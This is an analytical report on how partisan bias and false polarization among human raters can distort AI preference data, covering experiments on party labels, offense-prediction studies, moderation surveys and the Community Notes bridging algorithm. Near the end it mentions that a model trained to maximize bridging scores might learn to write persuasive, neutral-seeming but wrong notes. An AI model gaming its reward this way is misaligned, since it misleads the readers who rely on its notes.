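These percentages overstate the effect of the outlet. To keep the posts realistic, the researchers never paired Fox News with a pro-Democratic headline or MSNBC with a pro-Republican one, so like-minded outlets also tended to have headlines that favored the reader's side. Once they adjusted for the headline's slant and other features, the advantage of a like-minded outlet over "AI News" fell from 23 points to 15. An opposing outlet still did about as badly as "AI News". But participants were choosing which headline to trust, whereas feedback raters choose the better answer to a question, and these outlets have reputations that took decades to form.

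An experiment on preference data could use the same kind of choice. Democrats and Republicans would compare the same pairs of AI responses. Some comparisons would have no labels. In others, a note on one randomly chosen response would say that a Democratic or a Republican team had prepared it. A neutral note, such as "prepared by a volunteer team", would show whether any label at all affects ratings. To avoid deceiving the raters, researchers could have both a Democratic and a Republican team approve every response in advance, and write "approved" instead of "prepared" in the notes, so that either party label would be true.

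If A carries the out-party label and B has none, the Bradley–Terry formula becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B - \delta)$$

where $\delta$ is the source penalty in points of reward. For two equally good responses, a penalty of 0.4 would lower A's chance of winning from 50% to 40%. Detecting a change half that size, from 50% to 45%, would take about 1,600 judgments per condition from each party, and more if the same people judged many pairs. Comparing the two parties' penalties, which is necessary to know what happens to the gap, would take roughly twice as many.

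Raters normally see no labels, so the experiment would also have to ask which side they think wrote each response in an unlabeled pair. This question has to come after they rate the pair, because thinking about the other side can change their ratings. *'Us versus Them'*, an article from the Frankfurt School, a German business school, describes an experiment with nearly 13,000 Americans. Disagreement on political topics rose by between 8% and 35% when people first thought about a social group they saw as a threat.

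If raters guess the source after rating a response, a low rating can influence their guess, which is the same problem as in the table of 100 Republicans. A separate group should therefore guess the source without rating anything. If few of them could tell which side a response came from, the source penalty would rarely affect ordinary preference data, even if it was large when responses were explicitly labeled.

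Together, the two results give a rough estimate of how much suspicion about a response's source widens the recorded partisan gap. Suppose that an out-party label lowers approval by 10 points in both parties, that 30% of Republicans suspect a Democratic source for the unlabeled landlord response, and that 5% of Democrats suspect a Republican one. If suspicion has the same effect as a label, Republican approval falls by 3 points and Democratic approval by half a point, so the gap widens by 2.5 points. Suspicion probably has a weaker effect than an explicit label, so 2.5 points would be an upper estimate, as long as the separate group's guesses resemble those of the raters.

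Researchers could ask raters what each response recommends to learn why they penalize a source. If Republicans thought the landlord response was more lenient toward tenants when it carried a Democratic label, the label would have changed how they read it, as it may have done for the Austrian coders. Researchers could also include some recipes and code, because a penalty there would be very unlikely to come from reading the text differently.

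Finally, researchers could test whether false polarization contributes to the penalty by giving a random half of the raters a correction before they start, such as accurate figures on what the other party believes. If the penalty shrank in that half, exaggerated beliefs about the other party would be part of the cause. If those raters' beliefs became more accurate but the penalty stayed the same, dislike or distrust would be the more likely explanation.

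## How well do raters predict the other party's judgments?

If a task asks raters what the other party would think of a text, their misconceptions about that party can enter the dataset even when they don't know where the text came from. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* asked American raters to guess how members of other political groups would judge 2,310 YouTube comments, then compared the guesses with those groups' own judgments.

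### Asking Democrats what offends Republicans

The comments were posted under news videos by CNN, Fox News and MSNBC. 600 contained the word "gun", 600 contained "abortion", and 1,110 were a general sample. For the general sample, the researchers used nine automatic classifiers of offensive speech and drew equally from comments that nearly all the classifiers flagged, those that almost none flagged, and those on which the classifiers were divided.

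The raters were workers on Mechanical Turk. In a pilot with 117 of them, 66% were Democrats, 23% Republicans and 11% Independents. The researchers then planned for 20 raters per comment, reserved at least six places for each group, and reran the pilot comments under this rule. The final pool had 267 Democrats, 266 Republicans and 220 Independents. Each rater said how offensive they found a comment, then predicted how offensive members of each of the other two groups would find it.

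For the analysis, the researchers reduced these answers to yes or no and took a majority vote within each group. Every answer except "not at all offensive" counts as a yes, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for VOICED Dataset*. This low threshold helps explain why each group found more than 80% of the general comments offensive. It also means that a Democrat who guesses that Republicans would be slightly offended counts as right even if they were extremely offended.

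### Agreement beyond chance

When two groups each call four comments in five offensive, they will agree on most comments even if they answer at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If $p_o$ is the share of comments on which two groups agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the general sample, the Democratic majority found 81.8% of comments offensive and the Republican majority found 80.7%. By chance, both would judge 66.0% of comments offensive and 3.5% not offensive, so the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$, is 69.5%. They agreed on 79.8%, so kappa is 0.103 / 0.305, or 0.34.

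| Groups giving their own judgments | Same verdict | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Independents | 84.1% | 0.43 |
| Republicans and Independents | 82.5% | 0.39 |
| Democrats and Republicans | 79.8% | 0.34 |

These figures come from the paper's tables, and recalculating kappa from the percentages gives the same values. However, one of the paper's plots shows a kappa of only 0.32 between Democrats and Independents, which would make Republicans and Independents the closest pair. The plot may pool the general comments with those about guns and abortion. The percentages also fit a sample of 1,170 general comments better than the stated 1,110, but the difference is too small to matter here.

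All three groups reached the same verdict on 73% of the general comments. The parties disagreed on about one in five, so raters had many chances to show that they understood the other side.

### Guesses that hardly improve on the rater's own opinion

The next table compares the guesses with two much simpler methods: using the guessers' own verdict as the prediction, and predicting "offensive" for every comment.

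| Who guessed about whom | Guess correct | Own verdict correct | "Always offensive" correct | Kappa of the guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independents about Democrats | 86.2% | 84.1% | 81.8% | 0.46 |
| Democrats about Independents | 85.2% | 84.1% | 84.7% | 0.43 |
| Republicans about Democrats | 82.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% | 0.38 |
| Republicans about Independents | 83.7% | 82.5% | 84.7% | 0.37 |
| Democrats about Republicans | 80.0% | 79.8% | 80.7% | 0.37 |
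| Independents about Republicans | 82.1% | 82.5% | 80.7% | 0.35 |

Democrats correctly guessed Republicans' judgments for 80.0% of comments. Using their own judgments as the guesses would have been almost as accurate, and calling every comment offensive would have been slightly more accurate. Their guesses were still more informative than a constant answer, which has a kappa of zero and never identifies an inoffensive comment. But Democrats recognized only about half of the comments that Republicans found inoffensive.

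Trying to predict the other party's judgments helped Republicans more. Their guesses about Democrats matched Democrats' judgments three percentage points more often than their own opinions did. Republicans and Democrats predicted each other about equally well, with a kappa of 0.38 for Republicans predicting Democrats and 0.37 for the reverse. The researchers call Republicans the worst predictors, which is true only in comparisons involving Independents. Independents predicted Democrats better than Republicans did, and Democrats predicted Independents better than Republicans did.

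### Agreeing with each other and wrong about Republicans

In the paper's central result, Democrats' and Independents' guesses about what would offend Republicans agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.49, the highest in the general sample. Their agreement with Republicans' own answers was only 0.37 and 0.35. A developer with no Republican raters would have seen fairly consistent guesses and might have mistaken that consistency for accuracy.

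The tables also reveal how often both groups were wrong together. With yes-or-no answers, two groups make different guesses only when one is right and the other wrong. Democrats were wrong about 20.0% of comments, Independents were wrong about 17.9%, and their guesses differed on 14.5%. The share on which both were wrong is therefore

$$\frac{20.0\% + 17.9\% - 14.5\%}{2} = 11.7\%$$

When the two groups agreed on a guess, it was wrong about one time in seven. Agreement made a guess somewhat more reliable, but if the groups' errors had been unrelated, only 3.6% of the guesses they agreed on would have been wrong.

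### Exaggerations or plain errors?

Raters who guess wrong can either miss offense that the other group took or imagine offense that it did not take.

| Who guessed about whom | Comments guessed offensive | Actually offensive | Offense missed | Offense imagined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats about Republicans | 79.7% | 80.7% | 10.5% | 9.5% |
| Republicans about Democrats | 84.8% | 81.8% | 7.1% | 10.1% |
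| Independents about Republicans | 86.9% | 80.7% | 5.8% | 12.1% |
| Independents about Democrats | 88.4% | 81.8% | 3.6% | 10.2% |

Independents overestimated how often members of both parties would take offense. Republicans also overestimated how often Democrats would, but by less. Democrats' overestimates and underestimates about Republicans nearly canceled out, so their overall estimate of how often Republicans would take offense was off by only one point. These overall errors are unlike the large exaggerations found in studies of moral stereotypes.

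But exaggeration might not show up in the totals. Suppose 100 comments insult Republicans and 100 insult Democrats, and Republicans find 90 of the first group and 70 of the second offensive. Democrats who exaggerate Republican partisanship might guess 100 and 60. Both totals are 160 because the guess is ten too high for the first group and ten too low for the second. This kind of exaggeration would produce balanced errors like the Democrats', but so would random mistakes.

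To separate the two, someone would have to sort the comments by whom they attack, or count how often Democrats expected Republicans to disagree with them. If Democrats expected disagreement on, say, 35% of comments when the real figure was 20%, that would be false polarization. The published tables don't compare raters' own judgments with their guesses in this way, but someone could do so using the released dataset, which records both for every rater.

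In one of the paper's examples, a commenter wrote that Trump and everyone associated with "the insurrection" should be in prison. Republicans found this offensive and expected Independents to feel the same way, but Independents did not.

### Abortion and guns

On the two contested topics, nearly all the agreement vanished.

| Kappa between | General | Abortion | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats' and Republicans' own judgments | 0.34 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
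| Democrats' guesses about Republicans and the truth | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| Republicans' guesses about Democrats and the truth | 0.38 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
| Democrats' and Independents' guesses about Republicans | 0.49 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| Republicans' and Independents' guesses about Democrats | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.10 |

The same mismatch between agreement and accuracy appears on abortion, but there Democrats were the misunderstood party. Republicans and Independents agreed quite well about what would offend Democrats, yet neither group's guesses matched Democrats' answers better than chance. Carelessness alone does not easily explain this agreement, since careless raters would not have agreed with each other, but a shared stereotype plausibly could.

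The other zeros are harder to interpret. If Democrats had taken offense at exactly the comments that Republicans accepted, kappa would be well below zero. A kappa near zero means that the two sets of answers are unrelated, which does not look much like political conflict. Many raters may have answered carelessly, or almost everyone may have found almost everything offensive. Two groups that each call a random 95% of comments offensive agree on more than 90% of them and still have a kappa of zero. The paper presents the low values as evidence of deep disagreement, but that conclusion is premature without the underlying percentages for these topics.

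### How well could anyone have guessed?

A group's majority verdict is an unreliable target for prediction when it rests on six or seven people. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective*, a follow-up involving several of the same researchers, measures how much raters within each group agreed about the same comments. Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is zero when agreement is at chance level, was 0.21 among Independents, 0.18 among Democrats and 0.14 among Republicans.

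These values give a rough idea of how well one panel of raters could predict another from the same party. If the agreement among individuals is $\alpha$, the Spearman–Brown formula puts the correlation between the average ratings of two separate panels of $k$ people at

$$\frac{k\alpha}{1 + (k-1)\alpha}$$

With six people per panel, this is about 0.49 for Republicans, 0.56 for Democrats and 0.61 for Independents. So even a second panel of Republicans might have matched the first at no more than about 0.5. The Democrats' 0.37 therefore looks like much weaker evidence that they don't know what Republicans think. The estimate is crude because the alphas cover all the comments, including those on guns and abortion, where agreement was low. The limit for the general comments was probably higher.

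This noise also affects the central result. If the six Republicans who rated a comment were unusually sensitive, Democrats and Independents could both have described Republicans correctly and still been counted as wrong. This must have happened with some of the 11.7% of comments that both groups got wrong. Republicans also disagreed among themselves more than the other groups did, which could partly explain why they seemed the least understood.

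The follow-up uses nearly the same data as the first paper but ranks the guessers differently. It compares the most popular guess in one group with the most popular answer in the other, across all the comments. Republicans' guesses about Democrats scored 0.33, and Democrats' guesses about Republicans scored 0.25. Independents' guesses scored 0.35 for each party. Democrats appear to understand others least by this measure, whereas Republicans did in the first paper. Because the ranking changes with the measure and the choice of comments, it is a weak basis for deciding which party to recruit.

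The researchers nevertheless suggest that Independents can stand in for both parties when money is short. They warn, though, that raters from outside a targeted group are likely to miss insults that only its members would recognize. The first paper's figures give another reason for doubt, because Independents' own opinions matched Republicans' judgments slightly better than their guesses did. A developer using Independents as substitutes for Republicans might as well have asked only for their own opinions.

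The researchers dropped 25 raters whose answers rarely matched anyone else's, in nearly equal numbers from each group, and almost every measure of agreement rose a little. Some of this increase is automatic, because the filter selects for raters who agree with others. In a second dataset, on toxic comments, the same filter removed 12 of 232 Republicans, 3 of 352 Democrats and 2 of 219 Independents. The 12 Republicans may have been careless, or may have held views that were rare in that pool.

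### Which hate speech should a platform remove?

Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *Illusory interparty disagreement*, provide better evidence on the direction of people's errors because they controlled what each post contained. In December 2023 they surveyed 3,357 Americans, with quotas to match the population on party, age, education and other traits. They used a conjoint experiment, randomly varying several features of the posts at once so that they could estimate the effect of each feature separately.

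Each participant read descriptions of hateful social media posts that targeted Black people, Jews, Palestinians or White people. The posts came from a private citizen, an elected official or a college professor, and the poster's party also varied. They ranged in severity from criticism, through incivility and dehumanizing language, to incitement. Dolan (2024), in *Democrats and Republicans may agree more on hate speech than you think*, gives examples of the wording, from calling a group "stupid" to saying its members should be shot.

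Participants said whether they would remove the posts and whether they would suspend or ban the account if they ran the platform. They did this for four profiles, then predicted what a typical member of their own party would do with four more, then did the same for the other party.

Democrats were more willing than Republicans to act on every type of post, usually by about 10 to 20 percentage points. The smallest gap was 4.1 points, for banning or suspending accounts that had only criticized a group. The largest was 24.9 points, for removing dehumanizing posts.

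Even so, the parties had similar priorities. Both were more likely to act against posts about Black people and Jews than against posts about White people, and both became stricter as the language got worse. The main exception was posts about Palestinians. Democrats treated these more strictly than posts about White people, but Republicans did not.

The post writer's party made no difference to either side. This is evidence against a general source penalty, although hate speech is less open to interpretation than the statements in the experiments where party labels had large effects.

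Participants misjudged the other party in several ways. Democrats were actually stricter about every target, and the last column of the next table shows how each error changes the perceived gap in strictness.

| Error | Effect on the perceived gap |
|---|---|
| Democrats thought Republicans would act less often on anti-Black posts than they did | Wider |
| Democrats thought Republicans would remove fewer antisemitic and anti-Palestinian posts than they did | Wider |
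| Democrats thought Republicans would act more often on anti-White posts than they did | Narrower, or reversed |
| Republicans thought Democrats would act less often on anti-White posts than they did | Narrower, or reversed |
| Republicans thought Democrats would act less often on antisemitic posts than they did | Narrower, or reversed |

Only the first two errors necessarily make the parties look further apart in how much they would remove. The errors about anti-White posts fit the stereotype that Republicans protect White people and Democrats don't. These errors exaggerate the difference in the parties' priorities, but they may understate the difference in how strict the parties are about a given post. Republicans predicted fairly accurately how Democrats would treat anti-Black and anti-Palestinian posts.

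Asking about "a typical Republican" may have led participants to rely on stereotypes, as vicarious rating tasks can too. Participants had also just answered for themselves and their own party, which may have encouraged them to look for differences.

Whether a dataset shows agreement or disagreement depends on how the question is asked. Suppose 75% of Democrats and 60% of Republicans would remove an anti-Black post, while 65% and 50% would remove an anti-White one. A developer who asks raters whether to remove each post will record a 15-point gap on both, but one who asks which post is worse may record hardly any gap, because both parties rank the posts the same way. Solomon and colleagues call the disagreement illusory, which is a much better description of the parties' priorities than of their decisions about whether to remove a post.

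### A real disagreement about misinformation

Appel, Pan and Roberts (2023), in *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts*, found an even larger gap over false news. They analyzed answers from 1,120 Democrats and Republicans in a national survey panel in the summer of 2021. Each person saw two political headlines, one that suited their party and one that suited the other, each with a note that fact-checkers had found it false.

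| Answer about a false headline | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The platform should remove it | 69% | 34% |
| Would report it as harmful | 49% | 27% |
| Removing it would be censorship | 29% | 65% |

The researchers considered three explanations. The parties might disagree about which headlines are false, they might want to protect headlines that help their own side, or they might disagree about removing false content in general. The note was meant to rule out the first, but participants still rated about a fifth of the headlines as accurate. The researchers repeated the analysis with only those who recognized that the headline was false, and Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed. The result also held for eight headlines that both parties, on average, judged false to a similar degree.

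Protecting one's own side played a smaller role, and only among Democrats. They wanted to remove 75% of the false headlines that helped Republicans and 64% of those that helped Democrats. More than half of that difference seems to come from Democrats being more willing to believe headlines they liked, although this estimate rests on assumptions that a survey can't fully test. Republicans gave the same answer whichever party the headline helped.

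A rater who predicts that Republicans would leave more false headlines online than Democrats would is therefore right. In the survey, the parties differed much less over whether pro-Democratic headlines were accurate than over removal. Republicans rated these headlines accurate 21% of the time, and Democrats did so 25% of the time. So a rater who knew only that Republicans recognized a headline as false could easily guess wrong about what they would want done with it.

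The size of the gap varies too. On the general YouTube comments, Democrats and Republicans each thought that 23% of the comments their own group found offensive did not belong on social media. Appel and colleagues also cite research from about 15 years earlier in which Democrats were the stronger defenders of free speech, so a guess about the other party can be wrong because it is out of date.

### Questions that ask for a guess without saying so

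The raters of the YouTube comments knew when they were speaking for someone else, but many instructions are less clear about this. When the same researchers gave the task to a language model, they asked in one version of their prompt whether a text was "offensive/disrespectful to someone". A human rater given that question would have to decide who "someone" meant. The table illustrates some common forms of question with examples written for this report.

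| Question | Whose view the rater has to supply |
|---|---|
| Do you find this comment offensive? | Their own |
| Is this comment offensive? | Their own or the public's, as they prefer |
| Would a reasonable person find this offensive? | That of an imagined person, whose politics the rater chooses |
| Would the people it describes feel insulted? | The targeted group's |
| Which response would most users prefer? | That of all users, in whatever mix the rater imagines |
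| Would either side think this response is unfair? | Both parties' |

False polarization can distort answers to some of these questions more than others. In the landlord example, 70% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans approve of the response, but people guess 85% and 25%. Someone estimating approval among the whole public, and imagining equal numbers from each party, will average the two guesses and get 55%. This is close to the true figure of 60% because the errors about the two parties largely cancel.

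The errors don't cancel when a question depends on the less satisfied side, as questions in reviews of political neutrality often do. Suppose raters must flag any response that fewer than 40% of either party would approve of. The landlord response should pass, but a rater who believes the 25% figure will flag it.

The phrase "a reasonable person" may cause a different problem. Lawyers use it for a standard of judgment, so raters may not take it as a question about public opinion. If they do picture somebody, they could well picture a member of their own party, particularly if they consider the other party unreasonable. Since people also exaggerate their own side's views, the result could be worse than asking raters for their own opinions. If raters answered in percentages, all pictured members of their own party, and shared the average guesses above, the recorded gap between Democrats and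 Republicans would be 60 points instead of 20.

Some first-person questions also leave room for guesses about other people. Solomon and colleagues asked participants what they would do if they were in charge of a platform. Participants could answer from their own convictions or from a guess about which decision users would tolerate. It is unknown how often feedback raters make such guesses, but a developer could easily find out by asking some of them, after they rate an item, whose reaction they had in mind.

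## How do these errors change the combined label, and can other ways of combining ratings remove them?

A wrong guess about the other party and a source penalty affect a combined label differently, as two invented examples with simple numbers show.

### A wrong guess in a balanced pool

Suppose a developer asks raters whether most Republicans would find a certain comment offensive. In fact 40% of Republicans would, so the right answer is no. Democrats overestimate the offense, and 75% of them answer yes. Republicans answer from their own reaction, so 40% of them say yes. If $d$ is the Democratic share of the pool, then

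$$\text{share answering yes} = 0.75\,d + 0.40\,(1-d)$$

| Democrats in the pool | Raters who answer yes | Majority label |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 64.5% | Offensive (wrong) |
| 50% | 57.5% | Offensive (wrong) |
| 20% | 47% | Not offensive (right) |
| 0% | 40% | Not offensive (right) |

The combined label is correct only when Democrats make up less than about 29% of the pool. A developer who noticed the 70% and balanced the pool with party quotas would still get the wrong label, because half of the raters would still be guessing about the other half. Hiring more raters from an even pool makes a wrong label more likely. The majority is wrong 64% of the time with five raters and 94% of the time with 101.

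Averaging the answers doesn't help much either. With a pool split evenly between the parties, the average estimate of offense among Republicans is 57.5%, when the true figure is 40%. A pool with 20% Democrats gets the majority label right, but its average is still seven points too high.

The result depends on how Republicans read the question. If they thought about their party as a whole and only 20% of them said yes, 47.5% of an evenly split pool would say yes. That is less than half, so the label would be right. Democrats are also not always this far off. On the general YouTube comments described earlier, their overestimates and underestimates of Republican offense nearly canceled out.

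### A source penalty that looks like a tie

In the second example, both parties prefer response A to response B by 0.5 points of reward. But A contains a phrase that sounds Democratic, and Republicans take a full point off for it. (Experiments with party labels make such a penalty plausible, but nobody has measured one in preference data.) The Bradley–Terry formula gives

$$P_{\text{Dem}}(A \succ B) = \sigma(0.5) = 62\% \qquad P_{\text{Rep}}(A \succ B) = \sigma(0.5 - 1) = 38\%$$

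When the pool has equal numbers of raters from each party, the combined ratings show a tie between the responses and a 24-point gap between the parties. Both results are misleading, because raters from each party would pick A 62% of the time if they judged only the content.

Party balance doesn't help here either. A pool with 70% Democrats would get closer to the truth, because only Republicans apply a penalty in this example, but A would still lead by just 0.2 points instead of 0.5. And a developer who sees only the choices can't tell which party's ratings contain the penalty.

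A reward model trained on many such comparisons could also learn to give a lower score to any response that contains the phrase, because that is the easiest way to fit the data without information about who disliked A. The AI model would then avoid the phrase even with users who don't mind it. That may not matter if the phrase is a slogan, but it would make responses less clear if the phrase is the clearest name for something.

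### When each model learns from its own audience

Both examples assume a single rater pool, but companies that train on feedback from their own users each have a separate pool. People may also choose an AI model partly for political reasons. In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) studied how this sorting could affect the models.

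They start from an earlier experiment with 1,884 Americans, in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude. The partisan difference was about 10 percentage points in the first task and 20 points in a later task that paid people for accuracy.

To see how such audiences might affect a model, the researchers trained two copies of the same open model. One learned from an audience of 90% Democrats and 10% Republicans, and the other from an audience with those proportions reversed. The feedback came from synthetic users, which the researchers built from OpinionQA, a dataset of Pew Research Center survey answers that can be broken down by party.

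The model wrote eight responses to each of 500 survey questions, and each response had to choose one of the survey's answers. Fifty synthetic users then judged the responses. A synthetic Democrat preferred a response with the answer most popular among Democrats in the survey and rejected one with the least popular answer, and a synthetic Republican did the same using Republicans' answers. The researchers trained each copy with direct preference optimization, a method that adjusts a model toward preferred responses without a separate reward model. They then asked both copies 160 new questions and counted how often the answers differed.

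| Model | Questions answered differently (average of five runs) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.9% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 12.1% |

In all 15 runs, the copy with the mostly Democratic audience gave answers that were, on average, relatively more popular among Democrats. Some of this learning carried over to new subjects. When the researchers left a whole issue area, such as foreign policy, out of training, the two Qwen copies still disagreed on about 40% of the questions in that area. This carryover was less consistent in the other two models.

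The size of the effect depended heavily on how hard the researchers trained the models. With a gentler training setting, the copies of Qwen differed on only 3.1% of questions, and the copies of Mistral on 3.8%.

The synthetic feedback can also exaggerate the partisan gaps in the survey behind it, because each synthetic user prefers the answer most of their party chose. Suppose a question has two answers, and 55% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans choose the first. Every synthetic Democrat will prefer it and every synthetic Republican will reject it, so a 10-point gap becomes a 100-point gap. The method can hide disagreement too. If 90% of Democrats and 55% of Republicans choose the first answer, all the synthetic users prefer it, and a 35-point gap disappears. But the researchers trained on the questions with the largest partisan gaps, where the parties are more likely to favor different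 answers, so the feedback probably exaggerated disagreement on balance.

Törnberg and colleagues say they made the signal strong on purpose, and that a next step is to use feedback that preserves differences within each party. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn from exaggerated partisan feedback and apply it to new questions, but not how much real audiences are making real models diverge.

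The researchers tested pooling as a remedy in a smaller experiment, with one run per condition on a smaller Qwen model. They replaced part of each copy's feedback with feedback from the whole survey population.

| Feedback from the shared pool | Questions answered differently |
|---|---|
| 0% | 31.9% |
| 25% | 21.3% |
| 50% | 16.9% |
| 75% | 10.0% |
| 100% | 3.8% |

The main experiment never compared two copies trained on the same audience, so it didn't measure how often such copies would differ by chance. The last row gives some indication. With full pooling, both copies drew their feedback at random from the same population, and they still differed on 3.8% of questions. If chance plays a similar role in the larger models, it explains only a small part of their differences.

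Finally, the researchers simulated 5,000 users who repeatedly chose among four models, each of which learned from the users who chose it. Small initial differences between the models grew when users cared enough about political fit and the models responded strongly enough to feedback. Some estimates based on the two experiments met these conditions and others did not, so it is unclear whether differences between real models would grow.

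Pooling keeps models from diverging, but it doesn't correct the ratings. In both invented examples, the even pool combined everyone's feedback and was still wrong.

### A separate label for each party

The simplest alternative is to keep each party's ratings separate. In the first example, a developer who uses only the Republican answers gets 40%, which is correct. But finding enough Republicans is difficult. With six per comment, the majority answer would be wrong 18% of the time, and the vote would be tied another 28%.

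In the second example, separate labels would put A ahead by 0.5 points among Democrats and behind by 0.5 among Republicans. The developer would at least see the division that the tie hid. But the Republican label would still include the full source penalty, so the developer could conclude that Republicans dislike what A recommends, when they only dislike how it sounds.

According to *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026), most RLHF methods assume that all preferences come from a single reward function and treat disagreement between raters as noise. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) describes two ways to avoid this. One uses information about the raters to fit a reward function for each group or person. The other doesn't need that information and gives each response a range of possible scores instead of one number.

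A range could show that raters are divided over A, but comparisons alone may not reveal how wide it should be. An even split between A and B can mean that nobody cares which one wins or that two camps strongly prefer opposite ones. The same paper therefore adds rough quality labels for some responses to help determine the range.

Even with separate reward functions, the AI model still has to produce a single response. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes MaxMin-RLHF as a method that fits several reward models and is meant to provide equal treatment, so that the majority's view does not dominate. The natural way to do this is to maximize the score of the worst-off group. But comparisons don't fix the level of the scores, so the result can depend on where the developer puts zero. If the developer sets B's score at zero for each party, A scores +0.5 with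 Democrats and −0.5 with Republicans, so B is better for the worst-off party. If the developer instead sets A's score at zero for each party, A is better.

Another option is to give each user the response that their group prefers. Törnberg and colleagues tried this by training a single model on feedback from both parties, with the user's party stated each time. Mistral then answered Democrats and Republicans differently on about 19% to 24% of new questions, but Qwen did so on only 3% to 4%. If trained on data like the second example, such a model would not give Republicans a good answer because of one phrase in it.

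### Rewarding agreement across camps

Bridging methods look for items that people on different sides approve of. The simplest version, which *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) calls max-min agreement, ranks each item by its approval rate in the group that likes it least. PARETO uses a closely related measure called maximum equal approval.

In the first invented example, max-min agreement would use the lower of the two rates, 40%, and correctly label the comment as not offensive to most Republicans, but only by luck. If 60% of Republicans were offended and only 25% of Democrats guessed so, the rule would use 25% and wrongly give the same label. The rule makes an "offensive" label harder to reach whether or not most of the group is offended. That may be sensible for deciding what to publish, but it is a poor way to find out what a group thinks.

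The best-known bridging method is the one that Community Notes, formerly Birdwatch, uses to choose which notes to show on X (the new name for Twitter). Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe how it works. It needs no information about anyone's party. A rating is 1 if a user finds a note helpful and 0 if not, and the model predicts the rating that user $u$ gives note $n$ as

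$$\hat{r}_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u \cdot f_n$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes helpful, and $i_u$ is how generous this user is. The numbers $f_u$ and $f_n$ represent the viewpoints of the user and the note, and their product is positive when the two are on the same side. The system scores the note by $i_n$, its helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint.

To find these values, the system minimizes the sum of its squared prediction errors plus a penalty for large numbers. The penalty is 0.15 times the square of $\mu$, $i_u$ or $i_n$, but only 0.03 times the square of a viewpoint, so it is five times larger for a helpfulness score than for a viewpoint of the same size. The model therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint first, as far as it can, and a note gets a high score only if users with different viewpoints rate it helpful. Notes scoring 0.40 or more appear publicly,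 those at −0.08 or below count as unhelpful, and the rest need more ratings. The formula in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) uses the same penalties and thresholds.

In an invented example, left-leaning users have a viewpoint of −1, right-leaning users have a viewpoint of +1, and $\mu + i_u$ is 0.4 for everyone. The example leaves out the small effect of the penalties.

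| Note | Average rating from the left | From the right | Viewpoint $f_n$ | Score $i_n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides find it helpful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Only the left finds it helpful | 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| Both would, but the right marks it down for sounding left-wing | 0.9 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

The method works well when most raters are on one side. If 80% of the people who rate the second note are on the left, its average rating is 0.74, but its score is still 0.1. However, the method doesn't fully remove a source penalty. The third note would have scored 0.5 without the penalty, but it scores 0.3 and stays hidden. Half of the penalty goes into the viewpoint and the other half lowers the score, just as would happen if the right really disagreed with the note.

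Wojcik and colleagues, who all worked for Twitter, surveyed its users to compare notes chosen by this kind of model with notes that at least 84% of raters had called helpful. Democrats found the model's choices about three percentage points more helpful and Republicans about ten, which suggests that the model was correcting for a pool of raters that leaned left. But a gap remained in a later survey, where nearly 80% of Democrats and close to half of Republicans found the selected notes helpful.

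After a first round of scoring, the system also drops raters who agreed with the provisional labels less than 66% of the time, along with people whose own notes did poorly, and then fits the model again. In the early data, this removed roughly half of the raters. It probably removed many careless ones, but it could also remove someone from a small group who often disagrees with the majority.

The formula might also miss partisan differences if a developer used it on preference data. As *Rescuing Counterspeech* (2024) explains, the algorithm learns whatever viewpoints best explain how people vote, rather than starting from categories such as liberal and conservative. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X still allows only one dimension of viewpoint, to avoid overfitting. That dimension may well be partisan when people rate misleading political posts, but in a pool that rates everything from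 recipes to tax policy, it could easily be whether people like long answers. The method would then reward responses that appeal both to people who like long answers and to people who like short ones, without addressing the partisan gap.

Bridging is also selective. *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (Mündges, 2026) reports that only about 10% of the notes written on X ever appear. A platform can leave most posts without a note, but an AI model has to answer most questions, including those where no response pleases both sides.

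### Training a model on bridging scores

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De and colleagues, 2025) proposes using these scores for training, a method it calls reinforcement learning from community feedback. A reward model would predict how different types of users would rate a draft note. The system would calculate the note's $i_n$ from those predictions, and an AI model would learn to write notes with a high $i_n$. People would still rate the finished notes and decide which appear.

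They warn that a model that only maximizes the score may settle on a bland style that offends nobody, so they suggest also rewarding notes that try something new. They also warn that the model may learn to write notes that are persuasive and seem neutral but are wrong, because helpfulness ratings don't track accuracy perfectly.

X has since started something similar. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) reports that contributors guide the platform's AI writer partly through model training, and that AI writers have supported 86% growth in notes shown widely on X. In a separate feature, contributors rate AI drafts and suggest changes, and the AI may then revise the drafts. Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026) quotes X's Keith Coleman describing this as "continuous learning from community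 feedback".

*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026), a field test of AI-written notes on X, found a hint of the blandness problem. About 13% of the AI's notes reached "helpful" status, compared with 18% of human notes, but only about 1% ended up as "not helpful", compared with 4%. Cautious writing could explain this pattern, but so could a shortage of ratings. The AI's notes arrived later and so received fewer ratings, and the algorithm holds back notes that few people have rated.

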